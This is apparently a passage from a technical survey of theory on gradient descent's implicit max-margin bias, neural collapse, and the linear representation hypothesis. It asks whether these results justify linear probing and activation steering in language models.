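They also assume that the training loss at some point falls below a threshold that guarantees every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The main step of the proof splits the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it, and shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever θ turns. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the smoothed and exact margins converge to the same value.

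The guarantee is weaker for deep networks than in the linear case. Every direction that θ keeps returning to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin-maximisation problem, which are the equivalent of a zero gradient for a problem with constraints. The linear problem is convex, so any point that satisfies these conditions is the best solution. Vardi notes that in deep networks a KKT point may not be even a local optimum.

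The theorem also assumes the separability that one might hope to derive from it. The last layer computes f(x) = v·h(x), where h(x) is the last hidden activation. If f has the right sign on every training example, then v separates the last hidden activations by their training labels. Lyu and Li point out that assuming a perfect fit is unavoidable, since otherwise there is no positive margin to study. Other theorems address when training reaches such a fit, but some of them also assume separability. *When does gradient descent with logistic loss find interpolating two-layer networks?* (2020) cites one by Alon Brutzkus and colleagues, which guarantees zero loss for certain two-layer networks when the inputs themselves are linearly separable.

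The margin in this theorem is defined for the whole network, with the output divided by the length of θ, the vector of all the weights. *Position* (2026) uses the result to predict that, after training error reaches zero, the normalised margin of the activations in the last hidden layer should keep growing and the classifier should align with a max-margin solution. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because a hidden-layer margin depends on the lengths of v and h(x), which can change differently from the length of θ. The prediction also concerns only the training labels.

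Experiments suggest that ordinary training stays far from the theoretical limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin kept growing but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10^(−800), a level that few practical training runs approach.

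*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) proves a stronger result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Assuming that training converges in a suitable sense, the network reaches a global maximum of the margin rather than just a KKT point. The margin is relative to the variation norm, which measures how much total weight a function needs when it is written as a sum of hidden units. The theorem requires that the initial units cover all directions and that the network can fit any labels on the training inputs, so it also applies to coin-flip labels. Wide ReLU networks meet the second requirement whenever the inputs are distinct, although the main theorem covers only smoother units such as squared ReLUs.

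Training both layers can nevertheless help with prediction. Chizat and Bach prove an error bound for classes that are well separated in a few input dimensions, and its exponent depends on that small number, not on the full dimension. If only the output layer learns, the hidden units are fixed random features, and gradient descent finds the Euclidean max-margin classifier on them, as in the linear theorem. Chizat and Bach compared the two methods on 15-dimensional data whose labels depended on two coordinates. A network with 1,000 hidden units made fewer test errors when both layers learned, because it adapted its features to the labels it was trained on.

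### Different optimisers, different margins

The max-margin direction depends on how we measure the length of w. Consider two activations, (2, 1) with a positive label and (−2, −1) with a negative one. The directions (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) all separate them perfectly. The margin is largest for (2, 1) if w must have Euclidean length 1, for (1, 1) if no coordinate of w can exceed 1 in absolute value (the ℓ∞ norm), and for (1, 0) if the absolute values of its coordinates must sum to 1 (the ℓ₁ norm).

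Architecture can change the relevant norm. Vardi describes results for linear networks, which have multiple layers but compute only linear functions. Gradient descent still approaches the Euclidean solution when the layers are fully connected, but in two-layer networks with diagonal hidden weight matrices it approaches the ℓ₁ solution, which tends to use few coordinates.

The direction that training approaches also depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent keeps the Euclidean bias under suitable conditions on the loss and step size, according to the overview in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026). Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so coordinates with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Soudry and colleagues tested Adam on a two-dimensional example with one axis stretched twentyfold.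 After two million epochs, it had separated the data perfectly but had not approached the Euclidean max-margin direction.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam favours the ℓ∞ margin if the learning rate decays fast enough. They assume that the direction of the weights converges and the limit has a positive margin. For a linear probe, the direction Adam favours therefore depends on the coordinate axes. If we rotate all activations, the Euclidean max-margin direction rotates with them, but the ℓ∞ direction generally does not. Two researchers who probe the same activations with different optimisers can thus get different directions, even if both probes fit perfectly.

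Which margin Adam maximises, if any, also depends on the learning rate schedule. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) consider learning rates proportional to t^α in networks with L layers. Their earlier ℓ∞ result covers α < 1/L − 1. When α > 1/L − 1/2, they prove for deep linear networks that Adam does not maximise any single margin of the usual kind across all runs. A constant learning rate (α = 0) is in this range for any network with three or more layers. Each run still approaches a KKT point for a weighted Euclidean margin, but the weights depend on that run's history. In their simplest networks, changing only the starting point changes the final direction.

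These theorems omit a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With the constant included, gradients eventually become much smaller than it, so every coordinate is divided by nearly the same number and Adam ends up maximizing the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is negligible in most practical training. Which theorem is relevant therefore depends partly on when training stops.

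Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix with equal strength in all the directions the update affects. Gronich and Vardi prove that Muon is biased towards a margin based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) give experimental evidence that the choice of optimiser can also change which features a network uses. They marked each MNIST image with a bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so that both the handwriting and the pixel predicted the label. They tested the networks on images in which the two disagreed. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the handwriting, and one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The experiment does not test a margin theorem, and making the pixel brighter could reverse which optimiser did better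 on handwriting alone. Claims about which features "gradient descent" favours should therefore name the optimiser and the data.

### Sequence models and transformers

Most current networks are not homogeneous, because they have skip connections, bias terms or normalisation layers. Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of such networks was not well understood, and newer theorems cover special cases. One by Yuhang Cai and colleagues (2025) covers "nearly homogeneous" networks, whose output behaves like that of a homogeneous network when the weights are large. It requires the loss to fall below a bound that depends on the length of the weight vector, which is a stricter condition than a perfect fit.

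*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) shows that this condition can fail even with a single training example. The paper studies linear models that apply the same weights repeatedly, for instance by feeding their outputs back in as inputs. With a single weight w and an input of 1, the output is w after one step and w³ after three. The shorter computation soon dominates the gradient. At w = 3, the example with one step affects the gradient in proportion to e^(−3), or about 0.05, and the example with three steps in proportion to e^(−27), or about 2 × 10^(−12).

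The theorems prove a general version of this effect, assuming that the loss goes to zero, the direction of the weights converges, and each example's score grows at a well-defined rate. Only the examples with the slowest-growing scores determine the margin, while the others just have to be on the correct side. In experiments with one, three and five steps, the examples with the slowest-growing scores had the larger normalised margins. For models of this kind, the separator that training finds can therefore depend mostly on short sequences, even if long ones are just as important to the user.

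Several results for transformers simplify the model so that the original theorem still applies. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) studies a transformer whose output is linear in its trainable weights, so Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly, with each whole prompt treated as one example. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result for a minimal attention model that finds a matching earlier item and copies from it. The separator in that result distinguishes the matching item from the others and has no direct connection to a concept such as truth.

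*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs a transformer that computes a classifier while it reads a prompt. Each layer carries out one step of normalised gradient descent on labelled examples in the prompt. If those examples are linearly separable, the model's output approaches their max-margin direction as layers are added. The paper also shows that training a single layer and applying it repeatedly can produce this behaviour. The labels come from the prompt, so even here the theorem does not imply that the model has an internal direction for a concept nobody labelled.

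### Neural collapse

The closest thing to a result in which training itself makes classes separable is neural collapse. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020, after training three types of image classifier on seven datasets and continuing well past the point of zero training error. They measured the activations in the last hidden layer and found four changes:

- The activations of each class moved closer and closer to their class mean, relative to the distances between classes.
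- After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approached −1/(C − 1), which is −1 for two classes and about −0.11 for ten.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class aligned with the mean of that class.
- The network's prediction became the class with the nearest mean.

This result concerns activations that change during training, whereas the linear theorem treats them as fixed. The network can map inputs that are not linearly separable to activations that are. Zero training error already implies separability in the last hidden layer, and collapse then increases the margin relative to the spread within each class. When two classes have fully collapsed, each is a single point, so the difference between their means points in the max-margin direction. The difference between the classifier's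 two weight vectors also points in that direction.

Steering also works for this trained label at the last layer. If the output score is w·h, then adding αw to h raises the score by exactly α‖w‖², because no later layers change the result. This holds whether or not the activations have collapsed. Decodability still needs separate evidence, because the four changes were measured on training data, and a network can fit its training labels perfectly but predict labels for new data badly.

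The original finding was experimental. Later theorems show that collapsed arrangements minimise the loss in a simplified model with balanced classes and a penalty on large weights and activations. This model treats each last-layer activation as a free variable, so the inputs play no role and the same conclusion would hold if we shuffled the labels. The theorems explain how a sufficiently flexible network would arrange the classes it has to distinguish, but they give no reason to think that those classes correspond to natural concepts.

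Collapse can erase information about concepts outside the training labels from the last layer. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and half the photographs of each animal were taken indoors. If collapse is complete, all photographs of cats have the same last-layer activation, and no probe can recover from it whether a cat was indoors. Earlier layers may keep this information, but we cannot determine from last-layer measurements whether they do, or whether it is linearly separable there.

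Unlike these classifiers, a language model sees the same text continue with different tokens, so it cannot predict every training token correctly, and the phase after zero training error never begins. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens also cannot form the equal-angle arrangement in 4,096 dimensions, which allow at most 4,097 classes. A true and a false statement about Paris may well have the same next token after the full stop. Collapse towards next-token classes would then bring their activations together instead of separating them by truth.

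### What each result supports

Except in the simple case of a trained label at the last layer, these results don't cover what happens when someone changes an activation while the model runs, so they provide no general support for steerability.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues | Fixed, linearly separable examples | Gradient descent approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction | Separability is assumed; decodability follows only with a large enough margin |
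| Ji and Telgarsky | Fixed examples, separable or not | Max-margin direction for the separable group, finite solution for the rest | None |
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous network that fits all its training labels | The smoothed margin of the output rises; directions approach KKT points | Separability of training labels at the last layer is assumed |
| Chizat and Bach | Very wide two-layer network that can fit any labels; training converges | Largest margin in the variation norm | Prediction of training labels by the whole network, if the classes are well separated in few input dimensions |
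| Gronich and Vardi | Homogeneous network, positive margin, fast-decaying learning rate | Adam favours the ℓ∞ margin, Muon a spectral one | None; the optimiser changes which separator training finds |
| Katzhendler and colleagues | Linear sequence model, zero loss in the limit, convergent direction | Examples with the slowest-growing scores set the margin | None |
| Neural collapse (Papyan, Han and Donoho) | Image classifiers trained past zero error | Activations of each class gather around their mean | Separability of training labels at the last layer, on training data |

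## Does any theory of training yield a single concept direction?

For simplified models, theory yields a single concept direction at the output layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can give every pair of tokens that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", the same direction of difference. Adding a vector along that direction to the final activation then shifts the next-token odds as intended. At this layer, the claim that a concept can be read is nearly the same as the claim that it can be steered. The proof does not cover the middle layers, where probing and steering usually work best.

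### A model of text made of concepts

Jiang and colleagues assume that a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts underlies all text. A token determines the value of every concept. For example, "queen" might stand for royal, adult and female. A context determines only some of the values. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not its gender. The probability of "queen" then depends only on the concepts that the context has determined. The concepts may be statistically dependent, in which case a graph links those that depend directly on each other.

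The language model in this theory is just two tables. One holds a vector h(x) for each kind of context and the other a vector g(y) for each token, and the predicted probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(h(x)·g(y′)).

Real language models apply the same formula (the softmax) at their last step, with the final activation as h(x) and the unembedding vectors as g(y). But they compute h(x) through many layers. The simplified model here, like those of neural collapse, leaves out the network and lets training change each entry freely.

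Two tokens form a counterfactual pair if they differ in exactly one concept. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded in the unembedding if there is one unit vector u such that

g(a) − g(b) = βu, with β > 0,

for every counterfactual pair in which a has the concept and b lacks it. The length β may vary from pair to pair. They define linear encoding for context vectors in the same way, and the concept has a "matched" representation if both directions are the same.

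Requiring the differences between paired words to be parallel is stricter than requiring linear separability. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (0, 5) and "queen" at (3, 6), the vertical line x = 0.5 separates the male words from the female ones. But the difference from "man" to "woman" is (1, 0) and the difference from "king" to "queen" is (3, 1), so they are not parallel.

Jiang and colleagues call the differences within counterfactual pairs "steering vectors", but the term does not refer to an intervention. Their experiments measure the angles between these vectors, so showing that the vectors steer anything would require a separate argument.

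### Parallel differences from matching odds

Their first result, Theorem 3, doesn't involve gradient descent. In the softmax, the log-odds of token a over token b are h(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), because the denominator cancels. Suppose that in every context x that leaves gender open, the model gives "queen" over "king" the same log-odds as "woman" over "man", and both equal the overall log-odds of female over male. Then g("queen") − g("king") and g("woman") − g("man") have the same inner product with each of these context vectors h(x). Those inner products determine a vector's projection onto the space that the context vectors span, so the two differences have the same projection.

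The condition holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned the probabilities exactly. Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language, because the odds have to match in every context that leaves the concept open. The conclusion can also be trivial. If male and female are equally common, for example, the log-odds are zero and the projected differences are parallel only because they are all zero too.

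When concepts depend on each other, matching odds no longer guarantee a single direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a concept with k neighbours in the graph, the differences lie in a space of at most 2^k dimensions after a similar projection, which is eight dimensions for three neighbours.

### Where the max-margin theorem enters

Theorem 4 uses gradient descent to remove the ambiguity. It keeps only two contexts. One settles that the concept is present, with vector h₁, and the other that it is absent, with vector h₀. Both leave everything else open. In the model, a context that settles "female" gives "king" a probability of exactly zero. A softmax cannot output zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds towards infinity. For one counterfactual pair with difference w = g(a) − g(b), Jiang and colleagues write the loss as

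exp(−w·h₁) + exp(w·h₀).

This is the training loss of a linear classifier whose weights w are the token difference and whose two examples are the context vectors h₁, labelled +1, and h₀, labelled −1. If the context vectors stay fixed, Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies, and w approaches the max-margin direction for these two examples. Every counterfactual pair for the concept has the same two examples, so all the token differences approach the same direction.

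Suppose h₁ = (2, 1) and h₀ = (−2, 1), and training starts with a difference of (2, 1) for "queen" minus "king" and (2, −1) for "woman" minus "man". Both differences classify the two contexts correctly. If each grew longer without turning, the loss would go to zero but the cosine between them would stay at 0.6. Gradient descent also turns both towards (1, 0), the max-margin direction. The result depends on this implicit bias, since a low loss alone would not make the differences parallel.

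The theorem requires only that h₁ and h₀ differ, but the proof also requires a hyperplane through the origin that separates them. No such hyperplane exists if one vector is a positive multiple of the other, though this is unlikely in high dimensions. A more practical limitation is that convergence is logarithmically slow. The part of each token difference that is perpendicular to both context vectors never changes, and becomes negligible only because the rest keeps growing.

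The assumption of zero probabilities matters more, because real contexts seldom rule out a word completely. Suppose that in a female context "queen" is 1,000 times as likely as "king", but "woman" is only 100 times as likely as "man". In a male context, "king" is 1,000 times as likely as "queen", and "man" is 1,000 times as likely as "woman". The best log-odds are now finite, so there is no max-margin direction. With the context vectors above, the "queen"–"king" and "woman"–"man" differences that give these odds are about 22 degrees apart.

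Jiang and colleagues describe a case with three concepts in which the contexts settle too few combinations of those concepts. The differences for the second concept are then parallel among tokens that have the first concept, but point in a different direction among tokens that lack it. Whether each concept has a single direction therefore depends on the variety of contexts as well as on the optimiser.

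### Training both tables

In practice the context vectors also change during training. The simplest case has one context vector p, one token difference q, and the loss exp(−p·q). Each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple s of q to p, and the same multiple of p to q. Therefore

p + q is multiplied by 1 + s, and p − q is multiplied by 1 − s.

The sum of the two vectors keeps its direction and grows without limit, while their difference shrinks as long as the steps are small, so both vectors turn towards their sum. For example, if they start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both approach the direction (1, 1).

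Theorem 5 extends this to two context vectors and any number of token differences for one concept. These vectors must start out mutually orthogonal and equal in length, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly are. In the limit, the token differences become parallel to each other and to h₁ − h₀. This result is the most relevant to steering because h₁ − h₀ is this model's equivalent of a mean difference.

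However, this direction depends on the random initialisation, so the data alone do not determine it. In the proof, a weighted sum of the token differences and h₁ − h₀ keeps its initial direction throughout training, and all the vectors converge to that direction. The theory predicts a single direction per concept within one training run, but even in this idealised setting, a steering vector from one model may not work in another trained on the same data.

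### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on data generated from randomly linked concepts. They hid some of the concept values in each example and trained the two tables to predict all of them, usually by stochastic gradient descent. For each concept, they then computed the average cosine among token differences, among context differences, and between token and context differences.

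| Simulation | Token differences | Context differences | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 concepts, all combinations | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| The same, trained with Adam | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| 10 concepts, only some kinds of context | 0.957–0.974 | 0.915–0.946 | 0.934–0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations of values and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
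| 12 concepts, some combinations of values and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The result in the first row is better than the theorems guarantee, since these simulations train on all the concepts at once and do not start from exactly orthogonal vectors. The Adam results are less surprising given that all the token differences for a concept are classifiers for the same contexts, so any optimiser biased towards one particular separator would align them. The Euclidean margin affects only which direction they share.

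The last two rows are closer to real language, which has no word for most combinations of concepts. The token differences remain fairly parallel, but the context differences do not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations introduce extra zero probabilities that make the vectors less parallel. This matters for steering because mean-difference vectors come from contexts, not tokens.

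They also looked for the predicted alignment in LLaMA-2-7B (2023). One test used sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". They compared the difference between the two context vectors with the difference between the token vectors of the distinguishing words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, while two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. The alignment is in the predicted direction but very weak, since a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of nearly 88 degrees. In another test, differences between translated sentences aligned better with the token differences for the same two languages than with those for unrelated concepts.

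The partial alignment does not seem to validate the theory as strongly as Jiang and colleagues claim. The results support a tendency for the two kinds of vector to align, but a single shared direction would require cosines close to 1.

### What follows for steering at the output

Steering at the output layer follows directly from the softmax. The log-odds of token a over token b are h·(g(a) − g(b)), so if we replace the final activation h by h + αv, they change by exactly

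αv·(g(a) − g(b)).

This holds for any vector v and any model with a softmax output, however it was trained, provided we add v after any final normalisation. If we add v before normalisation, the model rescales the result, and the effect levels off as α grows.

A single pair needs no theory of training, because adding the vector v = g("queen") − g("king") always raises the odds of "queen" over "king". When the differences for many pairs are aligned, one vector works for all of them, which is an exact link between linear structure and control. If every difference has the form βu, then adding αu changes the log-odds of each pair by αβ, so it also raises the odds of "woman" over "man". If the concept also has a matched representation, the difference between two contexts works in the same way.

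The strength of a context difference's effect depends on its cosine with the token difference. At a cosine of 0.98, it is almost as effective as a vector of equal length along the token difference. At 0.042, it has to be about 24 times as long for the same effect, and the extra length pushes the activation in directions unrelated to the pair.

Even perfect alignment controls only the odds within each pair, so a third token may gain more than either and become the most likely output. Many concepts are also not properties of single tokens. After "The city of Paris is in", "France" makes the statement true and "Australia" makes it false, but neither word is true or false by itself. We could use the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" instead, but they form only one pair, and a single pair trivially satisfies the definition of linear encoding.

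In a middle layer, the remaining layers process the altered activation before it reaches the softmax. For small α, the change in log-odds is approximately

α(g(a) − g(b))·J(h)v,

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the middle one. This matrix depends on the prompt, so the same vector can raise the odds on one prompt and lower them on another. Skip connections provide some reason for optimism, since they carry the added vector to the end unchanged. But the later layers also respond to it, and Jiang and colleagues' theorems place no limit on that response.

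The theorems cover one token at a time, but behaviours such as refusal or honesty span whole answers. In an ordinary transformer, later positions do not use the final-layer activation, so changing it affects later text only through the token the model picks. We can add the vector again at every position, but the theorems still don't cover the answer as a whole.

Alignment also doesn't keep other concepts unchanged unless v is orthogonal to the token differences of every other concept. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this for concepts that are separated in the graph, assuming that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Changing the context vector to settle one such concept then does not change the log-odds for the other. They acknowledge that the conditions can fail in real language models.

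### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that reading and steering are one claim. They distinguish three notions of linear representation:

- Subspace: the differences within counterfactual pairs all lie along one direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe gives the probability of the concept.
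- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

The first implies the second at the output layer. If g("queen") − g("king") = βu, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are βh·u, so the same u works as a probe's weight vector for every pair. This probe measures which word the model is about to produce. A probe fitted on labelled text might also pick up correlated concepts, for example if French texts in the sample were mostly about men. The vector u avoids this because it comes from word pairs alone.

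Intervention is harder, because it requires a vector that changes one concept and leaves others unchanged. Park and colleagues require this only for "causally separable" concepts, which can vary independently. For example, gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't qualify, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

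A two-dimensional example shows why the best vector for reading a concept may not be suitable for steering it. Suppose the probe direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both the gender score and the language score by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. The gender probe (1, 0) and the steering vector (1, −1) differ, though each follows from the other once we know how language is represented.

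Park and colleagues make this conversion general by changing the inner product. The training loss does not determine which inner product to use, because changing the coordinates of the token and context vectors together can alter most angles without changing any prediction. They therefore choose an inner product uᵀMu′ under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. They prove that multiplying a concept's probe direction by M gives its steering direction. In the example above, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). Some choice of inner product is unavoidable, as Yao and colleagues' result on coordinate changes implies, and this one has a clear justification.

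To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that a randomly drawn vocabulary word's value on one concept is independent of its value on any concept separable from it. They also assume that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions and that their directions span the space. These assumptions leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

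The experiments on LLaMA-2-7B covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For all but one, the relation between a thing and its part, counterfactual pairs aligned with the concept's average direction much better than random word pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from words alone, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not.

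For steering, they multiplied the gender direction by M and added the result to the final activation for prompts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed those of "King" over "king". When the strength reached 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word. At 0.3, "king" was no longer among the top five, which included "lady", "woman" and "women". So the same word pairs supplied one vector for reading and another for steering, and both worked on text not used to find them.

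The rise of "queen" over "king" is nearly guaranteed once the pair aligns with the average gender direction, so it is more informative that one direction fits many word pairs. The evidence that other concepts stay unchanged is weaker, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the orthogonality reported for concepts appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can itself make unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal. A convincing test would compare the side effects of concept vectors with those of random vectors processed in the same way.

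The assumption about the number of concepts is also hard to satisfy. LLaMA-2-7B would need 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and several of the 27 in the experiments are not separable from each other. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. The original paper leaves the activations of intermediate layers to future work.

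### What the predictions determine

Jiang and colleagues study what gradient descent does. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask whether a linear property of one model must hold in every model with the same next-token probabilities.

They begin by showing what parallel token differences mean for predictions. The differences "easiest" minus "easy" and "luckiest" minus "lucky" are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when

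log [p("easiest" | x) / p("easy" | x)] = β log [p("luckiest" | x) / p("lucky" | x)]

for every context x, with a single nonzero constant β. Parallelism is therefore a testable claim about the model's outputs. It is also a demanding one. In a text about chess, the odds of "queen" over "king" depend on the position on the board, while those of "woman" over "man" do not. A model that predicts both kinds of text well cannot have exactly parallel gender differences for these pairs, so approximate alignment is the most we should expect.

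Two models can make the same predictions with different activations. Earlier work shows that their activations are related by an invertible linear transformation if the models have the same number of dimensions and, in one of them, the context vectors and the token differences each span the whole space. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models of different sizes that may not use all their dimensions. Two such models make the same predictions exactly when certain subspaces of their activations and token vectors are related by suitable linear transformations. Outside those subspaces, the models can differ arbitrarily, even nonlinearly. A concept might therefore be linearly decodable from the unused part of one model's final activations but not from the other's, and steering in that part would not affect the output.

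In the "all or none" result, Marconato and colleagues prove that either all models with the same next-token distribution represent a given question linearly or none do, provided that the relevant directions lie in the subspaces that affect predictions. The question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", comes after a text s. A model represents q linearly if the part of its final activation after s and q that determines the answer is a linear function of its final activation after s alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the activation after s can then reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no".

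This gives linear decodability a firmer basis than one training run would provide, but it does not establish which questions have the property. The probe also predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong. And the theorem requires exactly equal predictions over a shared vocabulary, a condition separately trained models won't meet.

Marconato and colleagues also define a form of steering that changes the most likely answer to one question while leaving the answers to others the same. They give conditions under which it follows from the linear property. In a transformer, this is a relation between two activations rather than a causal path. The final activation at the end of s is not an input to the computation of the answer to q, so editing it would not directly change that answer. An intervention has to act on an earlier layer, and the theorem does not describe earlier layers.

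### Theory beyond the output layer

Lee and colleagues emphasise in their survey that the guarantees by Jiang, Park and their co-authors apply only to the vectors that enter the softmax. All four theoretical analyses that the survey lists in support of the linear representation hypothesis concern the final layer. In experiments, however, separability tends to be clearest, probing errors lowest and interventions most effective in the middle layers. Several of the best-documented nonlinear representations, including a spiral for numbers, appear at the final layer. We would expect the opposite pattern if the softmax were the main source of linear structure. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

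They also connect the three notions at any layer by defining a feature's value as h·v, so adding αv always increases it. But a higher value at the edited layer does not establish that the model's behaviour will change, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot experiment illustrated.

A direction from the output layer cannot simply be reused in earlier layers. Yao and colleagues point out that activations at two places in a network can have the same number of coordinates but different symmetries, so moving a direction from one to the other requires an explicit map. Queries and keys in an attention layer are an extreme case because the layer uses only their inner products. We can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. This can change the angle between two query vectors, so that angle does not describe the function the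 model computes. Yao and colleagues also note that some linear features need more than one dimension. For example, language models represent days of the week and months on circles, and the computations that use them need more than one direction.

More recent theory often takes concept directions as given. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines a concept's vector as one that, when added, makes the concept more likely and leaves separable concepts unchanged. It then gives each attribute a threshold along its direction, so that the activations with that attribute form a half-space. A concept such as "bird" is the overlap of the half-spaces for "has feathers", "lays eggs" and other attributes. Concepts then form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a most general common subconcept and a most specific common superconcept. The theorem that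 this lattice exists holds for any set of directions and thresholds, including random ones, because every yes-or-no table of objects and attributes produces such a lattice. The theorem therefore can't explain why training would produce meaningful directions. The framework also assumes that the same vector can be used for thresholds and for steering.

For middle layers, the closest Lee and colleagues' survey comes to an explanation is an empirical result. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues studied when a linear map can turn a middle-layer activation for a subject, such as a country, into the final-layer representation of a related object, such as its capital. Such maps tended to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This suggests that word frequencies influence where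 linear structure forms, though Lee and colleagues consider the causal link unsettled. Such a map is also a matrix rather than a single vector, so it may move each country's activation in a different direction.

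## What does an accurate linear probe show?

An accurate linear probe shows that a concept label is linearly decodable on inputs like those in the test set. It does not show that the model uses the concept, because a model can compute information it never uses. It also does not show that the probe's weight vector isolates the concept, because the probe can rely on features that are only correlated with it.

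### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about one variable from another. The text of "The city of Paris is in France" already contains all the information about whether it is true, because that depends only on the sentence and the facts of geography. Processing the text cannot add any information, so by this measure an untrained network that gave every sentence a different activation would represent truth as well as any trained one.

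Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the observer. Choose a family V of predictors, each of which turns an activation h into probabilities for the label Y. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest expected log loss that any of them can achieve, and H_V(Y) the lowest they can achieve without looking at the activation. The usable information is

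I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only logistic functions of w·h + b, it is the information a linear probe can use. When half the statements are true, H_V(Y) is 1 bit, so a probe with a log loss of 0.4 bits on a large test set shows that at least about 0.6 bits are usable.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain Shannon information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them. Decryption makes this information usable without adding any Shannon information. A network's layers can do the same for a linear probe, so if probing accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the network has put existing information into a form the probe can use more easily.

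Activations can also fully determine a label without giving a linear probe any usable information about it. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is positive when they are equal. Together, the coordinates carry 1 bit of Shannon information about the label, but no linearly usable information. A probe that multiplies them would make no errors. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found a similar gap in Pythia language models. On a task that required comparing two tokens, adding a product of two linear scores to a linear probe raised the AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. They also prove that linear probes are the first step in a hierarchy of polynomial probes, and that the families in this hierarchy are the only finite-dimensional ones that stay the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates and shift of the origin. If a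 linear probe fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Fully random labels, like those used to test separability, would not reveal this memorisation, because no probe could predict them on new examples.

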